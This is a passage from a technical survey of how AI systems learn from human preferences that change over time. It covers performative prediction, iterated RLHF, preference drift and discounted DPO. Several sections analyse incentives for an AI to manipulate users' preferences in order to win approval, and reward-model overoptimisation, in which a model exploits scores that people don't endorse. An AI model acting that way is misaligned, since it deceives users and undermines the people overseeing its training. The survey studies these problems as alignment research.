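Here $\mu$ ranges over the possible environments, including facts about the person, and $\eta$ is a fixed rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment. The agent's policy affects how much it learns about $\mu$, but under any policy the average of its later beliefs equals its initial belief. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

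The radio service could meet this condition by using the listener's answer to estimate what they would have said after a balanced week. Suppose 40% of listeners would have said pop after a balanced week, and all of them still say pop after a pop week, but so many others join them that 90% now say pop. The service should give someone who says pop only a 44% chance of being a pop listener, and someone who says jazz no chance. Averaged over all listeners, the chance is still $0.9 \times 0.44$, or 40%. Filling the week with pop hits would cost the service 1 and make the answers less informative, so the service has no reason to do it.

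This requires an accurate estimate of how the service's behaviour affects people's answers. If the estimate is too low, the service will treat some of its own influence as evidence of their preferences. The designer also has to choose the reference point. Using "what the listener would have said after a balanced week" treats one possible development of their taste as authoritative, much as the natural shifts objective does. If a listener really came to love pop during the trial, the service would not count that new preference until the designer recognised it.

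An uninfluenceable learning process stops the agent from steering what it learns about its objective, but the agent can still change people by pursuing that objective. The system cannot alter the fact that the man initially wanted to be a poet, but acting on that wish still leaves him unhappy.

### Acceptable trade-offs and rules for influence

Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that assistance is impossible. People often help friends whose preferences are changing, without a theory of which preferences should count. Societies likewise hold elections even though no voting method has every property people might want. An assistant might therefore aim for trade-offs people find acceptable instead of a policy optimal by some final standard. This is reasonable, but the researchers give no test for whether a trade-off is acceptable. Surveying people afterward would have the same weakness as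 final reward, since the influenced Bob would approve.

Kanwal and Tran propose governing how preferences develop. They agree with Carroll and colleagues that AI systems influence preferences and that models should represent this. However, they object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They regard influence as unavoidable and not necessarily bad. Their proposed system would try to increase a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them.

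Their model represents beliefs separately from preferences, so it can at least describe the difference between misinforming Bob and changing what he wants. It also separates the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how options appear on a screen. This makes it easier to tell whether a learned policy or a design decision caused a change.

One of their limits, *inner coherence*, restricts how much the system may add over time to conflicts among a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. For example, an assistant that helps someone earn more for their family should consider whether the extra work keeps them away from that family. Another limit, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person, looking back at the end, not object too strongly to what happened.

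If reflective endorsement were the only test, the system would be allowed to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because Bob is pleased with the result afterwards. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs well grounded, and those limits would have to prevent this outcome. Each limit needs a measure and a threshold, and different choices would permit different kinds of influence. Kanwal and Tran describe their model as a sketch, so it is unclear whether anyone could estimate these quantities from ordinary behaviour.

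Some of the missing information might come from asking people in advance how an assistant should treat their later requests. Alice gave such guidance when she originally told the assistant to refuse certain future requests. Carroll and colleagues' reward functions can represent such a wish only indirectly, and the researchers suggest letting people explicitly evaluate changes in their own preferences. An assistant could then ask Alice whether she wants the rule to be binding, or to lapse if she still wants the burger after a day's delay. But her answer may also change over time, and the assistant may influence it.

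## When does a repeatedly retrained reward model converge, and to whose preferences?

Developers usually respond to changing preferences by collecting new data and retraining. Even if each new version changes people's preferences again, retraining may eventually produce a model that is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on the data its deployment produces would leave it unchanged. But this can happen either because the model has learned what people want or because their preferences have shifted to match it.

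### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues set out the general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let $\phi$ be a model's parameters, $D(\phi)$ the distribution of the data people produce once that model is in use, and $\ell(z;\phi)$ the model's loss on a data point $z$. Each retraining picks

$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi_t)}\left[\ell(z;\phi)\right]$$

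A stable model $\phi_S$ and a *performatively optimal* model $\phi_O$ satisfy different conditions:

$$\phi_S = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi_S)}\left[\ell(z;\phi)\right], \qquad \phi_O = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi)}\left[\ell(z;\phi)\right]$$

The stable model has the lowest loss of any candidate on the data that the stable model produces. The optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data it would produce.

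Suppose a music app forecasts that a listener will play a jazz track with probability $\theta$, and shows jazz more prominently when $\theta$ is high. The listener then plays the track with probability $0.2 + 0.6\,\theta$. If the app starts with a forecast of 0.9 and retrains repeatedly, its forecasts fall to 0.74, 0.64, 0.59 and eventually approach 0.5. At 0.5, the listener plays half of the jazz tracks, so the forecast is right on average and retraining doesn't change it.

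The stable forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 0 would hide the jazz, the listener would play 20% of it, and the error would be 0.2. A forecast of 1 would also give 0.2, because the listener would then play 80%. The stable forecast is the least accurate one between 0 and 1. The two optimal forecasts are more accurate because they make the listener more predictable. They are optimal for the model's loss, which may have little to do with what is good for the listener.

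Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when three conditions hold together. The data must be $\epsilon$-sensitive, so that moving the parameters by some distance shifts the data by at most $\epsilon$ times as much. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum with strength at least $m$, and its slope must change at a rate of at most $L$ as the parameters or data change. If

$$\epsilon < \frac{m}{L}$$

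there is exactly one stable model, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most $\epsilon L/m$. In words, people's response to the model must be weak compared with how sharply the loss singles out a best model. In the music app, $\epsilon$ is 0.6 and $m = L = 2$, so the distance to 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each time.

### When the deployed model is a policy

An assistant acts as well as predicts, so it can change the rewards and transition probabilities it faces. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, write $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ for the value of following policy $\pi$ in the environment that policy $\pi'$ brings about. A stable policy $\pi_S$ maximises $V^{\pi}_{\pi_S}$ over $\pi$, with the environment fixed at the one $\pi_S$ brings about. An optimal policy maximises $V^{\pi}_{\pi}$, where the environment changes with the policy.

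Their smallest example has one state and two actions. If the policy picks action A with probability $\theta$, the reward is $0.5 - 0.2\,\theta$ for A and $0.5 + 0.2\,\theta$ for B, with the size of the effect set to 0.2. B has the higher reward whenever the policy sometimes picks A, so retraining leads to a policy that always picks B and gets a reward of 0.5 per step. A policy that picks A a quarter of the time averages 0.525. For example, A might be playing an unfamiliar song and B playing a favourite, where hearing an unfamiliar song occasionally makes the favourites more enjoyable. Retraining misses this benefit because it compares the two actions in a fixed environment, where the unfamiliar song is the worse choice.

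Mandal and colleagues show that a stable policy always exists if rewards and transitions respond smoothly, but repeated retraining may not reach it. They guarantee convergence by adding a quadratic penalty that favours spreading activity evenly over states and actions. With $S$ states, and sensitivities of $\epsilon_r$ for rewards and $\epsilon_p$ for transitions, the penalty's weight has to exceed

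$$\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

For five states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, the bound is about 360,000, while the total discounted reward is at most 10 if each reward is at most 1. A penalty that strong would far outweigh the reward, and we could learn almost nothing from the resulting stable policy about which actions are good. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a much weaker penalty may be enough in practice.

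A stable policy can also be poor enough to matter. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an environment with five states and four actions, in which the reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy picks it. Retraining started from a policy that chose uniformly at random and never left it. Under that policy every action pays 0.25 and leads to each state equally often, so no action looks better than another, and a bonus for varied behaviour settles the tie in favour of staying random. With their discount factor of 0.95, the random policy earns a total reward of 5. Always picking the same action would earn 20. (The bonus for variety narrows the gap to 18.9 against 20, so by the objective that the algorithm was actually given, the loss was smaller.)

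Chen and Huang's own method tries small variations of the current policy, measures how well each one does in the environment it produces, and moves in the direction that improves the result. They prove that it reaches an optimal policy if the variety bonus is strong enough relative to the environment's response. But halving the error takes roughly 16 times as many evaluations, and their simulation used about 800,000, with 1,000 pairs of variations at each of 401 steps. For a real assistant, every evaluation would mean deploying a variant and waiting for people to adapt to it.

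An optimal policy also isn't obviously what a user should want. If the reward is the user's approval at each moment, then maximising $V^{\pi}_{\pi}$ includes searching for the change to the user that most increases approval. Carroll and colleagues found this incentive in real-time reward. Retraining with the environment held fixed doesn't reward the system for such changes, although they may still happen by accident.

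People also take time to adjust. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by making each round's environment depend on its previous state as well as on the current policy. The environment approaches a limit if developers keep one policy in place, but if they retrain every round, they fit each policy to people who are still adapting to the last one, much as an observer would misread Ana before she noticed Ben's new habits.

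Delayed retraining keeps each policy in place for several rounds before retraining. If people close a tenth of the remaining gap each round, they need 22 rounds to make 90% of the adjustment. Rank and colleagues also propose a mixed version that trains on the data from the waiting rounds instead of discarding it. This version needs fewer samples per round when the environment depends strongly on its past, and in their simulations it converged significantly faster than the other two methods.

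### A signal the model did not create

The guarantees so far require the model's influence to be weak or the penalty to be strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows the influence to be as strong as one likes but assumes that part of what people do is independent of the model. Take a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video $x$, and promotes those with high predictions. If it deploys predictor $h$, the average watch time is

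$$\alpha f^*(x) + \beta h(x)$$

Here $f^*$ is the *stable signal*, such as the video's quality, and $\alpha$ is its strength. The coefficient $\beta$ measures feedback from the prediction to the outcome. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann rule.) The platform retrains by least squares, with a penalty of weight $\delta$ on large predictions, which gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

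Promotion also changes which videos people see, but this doesn't affect the best prediction for any video, because the predictor can fit each one separately.

The only fixed point is $\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}f^*$, and retraining converges to it from any starting point if $|\beta| < 1+\delta$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.9$ and no penalty ($\delta = 0$), the fixed point is $2f^*$. Raising $\beta$ to 1.2 makes predictions diverge, but a penalty of $\delta = 0.5$ restores convergence, to about $0.67f^*$.

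To see how this affects a ranking, suppose one video has a quality of 10 minutes and another a quality of 5, but the platform initially predicts 2 for the first and 8 for the second.

| Feedback $\beta$ | Penalty $\delta$ | Predictions after 5 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.4 and 8.8 | 20 and 10 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 19.9 and 27.3 | Both grow without limit, and the worse video stays ahead |
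| 1.2 | 0.5 | 5.1 and 4.9 | 6.7 and 3.3 |

In the first and third rows, the ranking is correct from the fifth round on, even though the quality signal is much weaker than the feedback. In the second row, the platform's initial mistake is permanent.

The predicted watch times are less reliable than the ranking. In the first row the final predictions are accurate, because people do watch for 20 and 10 minutes, but 90% of that time comes from the promotion. In the third row the platform predicts 6.7 minutes for a video that people watch for 10. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the order of the alternatives. That order is enough to decide which video to show next, but not whether someone would be better off not watching at all.

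Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback without waiting for convergence. Subtracting one update from the next gives

$$f_{t+2} - f_{t+1} = \frac{\beta}{1+\delta}\,(f_{t+1} - f_t)$$

In the first row, the first three predictions for the better video are 2, 3.8 and 5.42. The increases are 1.8 and 1.62, and their ratio is 0.9, which is $\beta$. The part that doesn't depend on the model is $3.8 - 0.9 \times 2 = 2$, so the platform can calculate the final prediction directly as $2/(1-0.9) = 20$.

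This is fragile when $\beta$ is near 1. If people's own interest in the video rises by 5% between the two retrainings, the independent part becomes 2.1, the third prediction becomes 5.52, and the ratio becomes 0.956. The same calculation then gives a final prediction of 42.5, when the right answer is 21. Hardt notes that two steps no longer identify the feedback if the environment is also changing for other reasons.

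A platform shouldn't aim for a stable point merely because it is stable. With $\beta = 1.2$ and no penalty, the stable point is $-f^*$, which ranks everything backwards. (Minutes can't be negative, but the same recursion holds for models that predict the log-odds of a click, which can be.) Retraining moves away from that point, but a developer who used the two-step method would jump straight to it.

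If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of $f^*$ for positive feedback of any strength, unless the platform starts with exactly the reverse of the right predictions. Recovery may be slow. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 10$, it takes about 35 rounds before the proof guarantees that the error has halved.

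The ranking result also depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. Suppose the better video has a feedback of 0.5 and the worse one has a feedback of 0.9, because people mostly watch it when it comes on next. Their independent parts are still 2 and 1, but the predictions settle at $2/0.5 = 4$ and $1/0.1 = 10$. Retraining converges and the predictions are accurate, but the worse video ranks first. Hardt gives the formula for this case and notes that the stable point need not align with the stable signal. The platform could still recover the right order by estimating each video's feedback separately, but not by retraining alone.

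### Preferences that follow the output

Hardt's people have a fixed core that the model can't touch. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study people who have none. Users see several outputs from a generative model and pick one, and developers train the next model on the chosen outputs, possibly mixed with outside reference data. If $p_t(x)$ is the share of output $x$, then

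$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the share of user-selected output in the training data and $H_t(x)$ is above 1 for outputs that users pick more often than average. Users choose by the Boltzmann rule with sharpness $\tau$, scoring each output by how well its features match their preference vector $w_t$. That vector then drifts towards $v(p_{t+1})$, the average features of the new model's output:

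$$w_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,w_t + \rho\,v(p_{t+1})$$

The second equation has no term that returns users to their original preferences. If the system converges, their preferences equal the average of what the model produces.

For example, a model might write in a plain style 60% of the time and an ornate style 40% of the time, for users whose preferences have the same weights, 0.6 and 0.4. With $\tau = 1$ and many candidates to choose from, selection multiplies the odds of the plain style by $e^{0.6-0.4}$, or 1.22. If developers train only on the selected output ($\eta = 1$), the next model is plain 65% of the time. Users' preferences also shift toward the plain style, which strengthens the next round of selection, and the ornate style eventually disappears. If the model had started at 40% plain, with users' preferences weighted the same way, the plain style would have disappeared instead.

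Training only on what users select narrows a model's output even when preferences are fixed, but in that case the output converges to what users liked best. Wei and colleagues prove that when preferences shift toward the output, any item with distinct features can take over if it starts with a large enough lead. The outcome then reflects who or what was ahead at the start, even though everyone ends up satisfied with it.

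Reference data can prevent this. Wei and colleagues prove that the system has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from every starting point, if

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2 + e^{2\tau}), \quad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

At $\tau = 1$, $L_p$ is about 139 and $L_w$ about 109, so $\eta$ must be below 0.0028, which means that fewer than three in every thousand training examples could come from the model.

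The general condition appears far stricter than necessary. In the example with two styles, assume the reference data are evenly split and preferences have finished adapting to the output. Selection then turns a small lead $u$ in one style's share into $u(1+\tau/2)$, and mixing in the reference data reduces it to $\eta\,u(1+\tau/2)$. The lead shrinks to zero if $\eta$ is below $2/(2+\tau)$. At $\tau = 1$ this limit is two thirds, more than 200 times what the general condition allows.

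Experiments gave similar results. Wei and colleagues used simulated users and $\tau = 5$ to retrain an image generator for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. When the generator was trained only on selected images, its share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% if the users initially preferred airplanes, and its output moved towards cats if they preferred cats. When 90% of the training data was reference data spread evenly over the classes, the output stayed close to even in both cases. The general condition at $\tau = 5$ would require $\eta$ to be below about one ten-billionth, so the experiment looked stable with $\eta$ a billion times above that limit.

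These runs are weaker evidence about changing preferences than about narrowing output. The simulated users moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, which adds up to at most 18% over 20 rounds, and they began with a strong preference for the class that came to dominate. Users with fixed preferences would have produced much the same result. The experiments also built the equation for preference drift into the simulated users, so the results can't show whether real people follow it.

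### Whose preferences the stable point contains

Both papers prove convergence to a single point under suitable conditions, but they rest on different assumptions about whether any part of what people want is independent of the model. The meaning of that point depends on this assumption.

In Hardt's recursion, if $\alpha$ is positive and feedback is uniform, retraining removes the influence of the developer's initial guess and keeps the order of $f^*$. If $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ and there is no penalty, the recursion becomes $f_{t+1} = f_t$. Every possible predictor is then stable, people confirm whichever one the platform started with, and the learned objective contains no information about them. In both cases, the logs could show equally accurate predictions that no longer change.

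With enough reference data, the system of Wei and colleagues also converges to a stable point that doesn't depend on the original preferences of either the model or the users. Two groups of users with opposite tastes would end up with the same taste, which depends on the reference data, the mixing share and the sharpness of choice. If the reference data come from people, the stable point reflects those people's preferences, not necessarily the users'.

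Wei and colleagues use this as a design tool. In one test, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, and assumed that reference data for those classes cost more to collect. An even mix of reference data left all four below 8% with $\eta = 0.5$ but met the target with $\eta = 0.2$. A mix chosen by their algorithm met it with $\eta = 0.67$, at about two thirds of the cost of the successful even mix. Protecting variety is a reasonable aim, but the developer picks the classes and thresholds, and in this model users' tastes adapt to those choices.

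Real preferences probably lie between the two assumptions, and where they lie depends on the subject. Most people in the study by Kirk and colleagues stood by their broad wishes for AI, which suggests that a sizeable part of those wishes is stable. Someone's taste in a genre they discovered through the app may have only a very small stable part. Convergence from different starting models would not show which assumption is closer to the truth, because both theories predict it under some conditions. Comparing users with similar people who had never used the system would be more informative.

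Even a positive $\alpha$ guarantees only that something in the data is independent of the model. Retraining would preserve this stable signal whether it is a video's quality, a misleading thumbnail, or annotators' lasting habit of favouring long answers.

### Retraining against a fixed judge

In *iterated RLHF*, developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the current language model's answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and train the language model again. They do this mainly to reduce *overoptimisation*, in which a language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

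Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a simulated labeller, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The reward models that learned from it had 70 million or 160 million. Each round collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Over the rounds, the small reward models' scores moved closer to the labeller's. In the first round, the labeller gave negative scores to language models that had moved far from their starting point. By the fourth round, models that had moved equally far still got positive scores. The gains tapered off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

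The two choices that mattered most were the reward model's training data and the language model's starting point each round. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones, and restarting the language model from the same initial version each round was the most reliable approach. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's language model, its average score from the labeller stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.

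Keeping old data helps in Wolf and colleagues' setting because the labeller never changes, so the old comparisons are still correct. If the labellers' preferences had drifted, some of those comparisons would be wrong, and keeping them would be less attractive. In another of Hardt's results, keeping old data slows learning because the old text carries the errors of earlier models. Hardt considers a language model trained on a pool that grows each round by nine parts model-generated text and one part fresh human text, and shows that halving the remaining error eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about a thousand. If developers discard the old text and keep the same proportions, halving the error takes only seven more rounds.

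Iterated RLHF fits the theory of Perdomo and colleagues, with the reward model as $\phi$ and the trained language model's answers as the data. Wolf and colleagues explain why the theory's convergence guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the data, but a small change in reward can completely change the best policy. If two answers score 1.00 and 1.01, a policy that maximises reward always gives the second. Lowering the second answer's score by 0.02 makes the policy always give the first.

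A penalty for moving away from the initial language model reduces this effect. If the penalty has weight $\kappa$, the best policy multiplies the initial odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\kappa}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. At $\kappa = 0.1$, a 0.02 change in $\Delta r$ shifts the odds by a factor of 1.2. At 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used, it shifts them by a factor of $e^{200}$. So the guarantee of geometric convergence fails, although the process might still converge. Four rounds with shrinking gains are consistent with convergence but too few to establish it.

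A fixed labeller doesn't ensure a good result either. Suppose answers differ only in their length $x$, in hundreds of words, and people's true rating is $3x - x^2$. They like 150 words best, at 2.25, and rate 300 words at zero. The reward model can only represent scores of the form $\phi x$. Developers refit it every round to match the true rating at the current length, so $\phi = 3 - x$. Below 300 words, $\phi$ is positive and the model scores longer answers higher, so the answers keep growing. They stop changing at 300 words, where $\phi$ is zero. The reward model scored the current answers correctly in every round, but the process converged to answers that people rate at zero.

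Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse this kind of failure in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. Standard training follows the slope of the current reward model, here $3 - x$, as if the reward model were fixed. The full slope has a second term for the effect of current answers on the next reward model. In the example, each increase in $x$ lowers $\phi$ by the same amount, so the second term is $-x$ and the total is $3 - 2x$. The total is zero at $x = 1.5$, or 150 words, the length people like best.

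Gauthier and colleagues approximate the missing term and add it to the language model's training. They report that this prevented the collapse in controlled simulations and in training the small language model Llama-3.2-1B. In their smaller experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true ratings, as in the example. Wolf and colleagues also got better results from their larger reward models.

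The correction works because new ratings are truthful. When a policy exploits an overrated kind of answer, new ratings lower the score for that kind of answer, so optimizing for future scores discourages the exploitation. Gauthier and colleagues, like Wolf and colleagues, keep the true ratings fixed throughout. If reading longer answers made people like them more, optimizing for future scores would encourage the policy to change people's taste, because the higher ratings that followed would count as a gain.

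## Can a learner keep up with a moving target?

When people's preferences keep changing, a learner can track them, usually by giving more weight to recent data. How well this works depends on how much the preferences change, how evenly they change, and whether the learner's own behaviour is changing them.

### How much old data to keep

A *variation budget* is an upper limit on the total change over a period. If $\theta_t$ is the list of numbers that describes someone's preferences at time $t$, a budget of $B_T$ over $T$ steps means that

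$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\| \le B_T$$

The budget doesn't restrict when the change happens. A budget of 1 allows one jump of size 1 or a thousand shifts of 0.001.

There may be no single choice that always suits a person who changes, so work on drift uses *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner with the best choice at each moment.

Suppose preferences drift evenly and the learner averages the last $w$ observations. Random noise causes an error of about $1/\sqrt{w}$, which favours a long window. But the oldest observations are out of date by up to $wB_T/T$, which favours a short one. The two errors are equal at

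$$w = (T/B_T)^{2/3}$$

With $T = 1{,}000$ steps and a variation budget of $B_T = 1$, the learner should keep about 100 observations, which makes the error at each step about 0.1. The total error grows as $B_T^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$, the standard cubic rate for variation budgets, which *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) traces to earlier work on bandits. Halving the average error requires drift that is eight times slower. If people drift at a constant rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the average error never falls to zero.

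*Discounting* replaces the window with weights that fade gradually, so a choice made $k$ steps ago counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as the latest one. (This $\gamma$ discounts old data, not future rewards.) Suppose someone picks desk layout B 27% of the time for 50 mornings, then changes their mind and picks it 73% of the time. Ten mornings after the change, a learner estimates how often they now pick B.

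| Discount $\gamma$ | Average estimate | Typical error from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 35% | 6 points | 39 points |
| 0.9 | 57% | 10 points | 19 points |
| 0.5 | 73% | 26 points | 26 points |

Without discounting, the learner still infers that the person prefers layout A. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the estimate is right on average but is based on the equivalent of three mornings of data. The middle value of $\gamma$ gives the best results here, but it would have raised the error from 6 points to 10 if the person's preference had never changed.

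### Discounted preference learning

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Their method, NS-DPO, requires a date $t_i$ for each comparison and minimises

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \ln \sigma\!\left(\tau \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)} - \tau \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a'_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'_i \mid x_i)}\right)$$

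Here $a_i$ is the answer the annotator preferred to $a'_i$ for prompt $x_i$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The loss falls as training raises the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, and it gives recent comparisons the most weight. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO.

For a model with $d$ parameters, the analysis sets

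$$\gamma = 1 - \left(\frac{B_T}{dT}\right)^{1/2}$$

so faster drift means faster forgetting. In the researchers' synthetic test, eight parameters move a total distance of about 3.14 over 100 steps. The formula gives $\gamma \approx 0.94$, a memory of roughly 16 steps.

Their proof separates the *learning* error, caused by noise in limited data, from the *tracking* error, caused by drift. With $n$ comparisons, the expected loss in reward is at most of order

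$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed budget, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are fixed. The proof covers a simple class of policies, requires some data from every time step, and assumes that the developer knows the budget. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, then $\gamma$ stays the same and collecting for longer no longer improves the guarantee.

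In the synthetic test, NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of held-out pairs correctly for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, so the exact value mattered little. Ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window of the ideal length matched NS-DPO but took more training steps.

Son and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three kinds of simulated drift. In one, answers to survey questions about global issues shifted gradually from typical American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO ranked over 60% of pairs correctly, against about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped ordinary DPO.

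In another test, one reward model labelled the early comparisons and a different one labelled the rest. NS-DPO beat the standard methods by up to 20% when the change came late and affected most pairs. It matched ordinary DPO when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and when nothing changed.

The third test shifted from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. When the shift was gradual, NS-DPO beat DPO by over 10%. For a sudden shift, the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the known date of the change, which gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer with real data would have to guess that date, although the synthetic results suggest that a rough guess may be enough.

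### Drift, noise and partial change

Real people also give inconsistent answers without changing their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session.

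On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to one session also agreed less with models fitted to later ones as the gap between sessions grew, which random slips alone would not explain. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. A model's error rate was 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones.

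Discounting older choices makes sense when a person has reconsidered how to allocate kidneys, but it wastes data when their answers changed only because they were tired. Even a systematic change may not be worth following. A participant who stops considering a patient's dependants may have thought harder about fairness or may just want to finish the survey sooner. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow considered changes and ignore arbitrary ones, and that choices alone are a poor way to tell them apart.

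Some preferences may also change while others persist. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analyses 1,554 sustained interests in records of real user engagement. People kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded. Engagement is an imperfect measure of preference, but these results suggest that discounting all past evidence equally would discard a lot that is still valid.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system designed to forget only the preferences that have changed. The system chooses which of several language models' answers to show a user and sees a rating for only that answer. It tracks its uncertainty about each combination of features. When a prediction is off by more than is usual for that user, the system becomes more uncertain about the features of that answer but not about others. For example, if someone who liked short answers starts preferring long ones, the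 system should try different lengths again without relearning how formal to be.

The researchers tested PEARL on ratings from the 1,500 original participants in the study that Kirk and colleagues later followed up, and simulated changes in preference. Under moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than a simple rule that always chooses the answer with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as the simple rule. Models that stopped learning scored 0.480, below the 0.537 for choosing at random.

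PEARL's running average of errors gives the latest error 70% of the weight, so PEARL can react to a change after a single answer, but a careless answer can also look like a change. The forgetting step ran in about 40% of interactions, so ordinary noise probably triggered it often.

Other recent methods change different parts of the process:

- Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, update DPO's reference model, which otherwise holds the trained model close to an outdated starting point. A candidate replaces the reference only if it scores better and stays within a set distance of it. The scores came from automatic tests on tasks such as route planning, not from people.
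- *SPRInG* (2026) personalises a language model by combining selective updates with retrieval of a user's past interactions, because real drift tends to be gradual and noisy.
- *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* avoids retraining by having a model infer the current reward function from a few comparisons in its input.

### When nobody knows the budget

Son and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues both assume that the variation budget is known, but developers rarely know it. *Bandit-over-bandit*, which *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) credits to Cheung and colleagues, avoids this assumption by running a second learner on top of the first. The second learner treats each possible window length as an arm of a bandit and learns which earns the most reward.

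The search adds regret. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) gives this method's regret as about $T^{2/3}B_T^{1/3} + T^{3/4}$ in one common setting, where the second term comes from not knowing the budget. With 10,000 rounds ($T$) and a budget ($B_T$) of 1, the terms are 464 and 1,000, so the second is larger. A later method by Wei and Luo achieves close to the best possible rate without knowing the budget.

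Those results assume that the learner sees a numerical reward. If it sees only comparisons between options, it can be impossible to achieve the ideal rate, where regret grows only as $\sqrt{KLT}$ for $K$ options and an unknown number $L$ of significant shifts. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) proves that no algorithm can guarantee this rate if the only assumption is that one option beats every other more than half the time.

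Adding strong stochastic transitivity is still not enough for the guarantee. This condition requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as reliably as A beats B and as B beats C. The guarantee becomes possible if A's margin over C is also never more than the other two margins combined. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, but real annotators may not.

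Low dynamic regret also doesn't mean the learner has identified the reward function. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) points out that most of this theory concerns making good decisions under drift, and that the theory of recovering a hidden objective from behaviour is much less developed.

### A partner who changes

A person who works with an assistant may change partly in response to it. In *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) study two agents, an assistant and a person, who share a reward and repeat a task for $T$ episodes. The assistant knows the rules and the reward function, and it sees the person's whole policy after each episode. Their method requires a limit on how fast the person changes, but unlike methods that model how a demonstrator learns, it doesn't need a theory of why the person changes.

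Radanovic and colleagues use a *double recency bias* to make the assistant forget old data gradually. The assistant works out one policy from the latest episode, another from the last two, and so on up to the last $\Gamma$ episodes, then plays the average of these policies. More recent episodes influence more of these policies, so the assistant's behaviour changes smoothly as old data loses influence. Restarting the assistant's learning at regular intervals would also discard old data, but it would change the assistant's behaviour abruptly, and a person might react badly to that.

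The guarantee requires the person's action probabilities to change between consecutive episodes by at most about $T^{-\alpha}$, for some $\alpha$ above zero. The assistant's regret then grows no faster than

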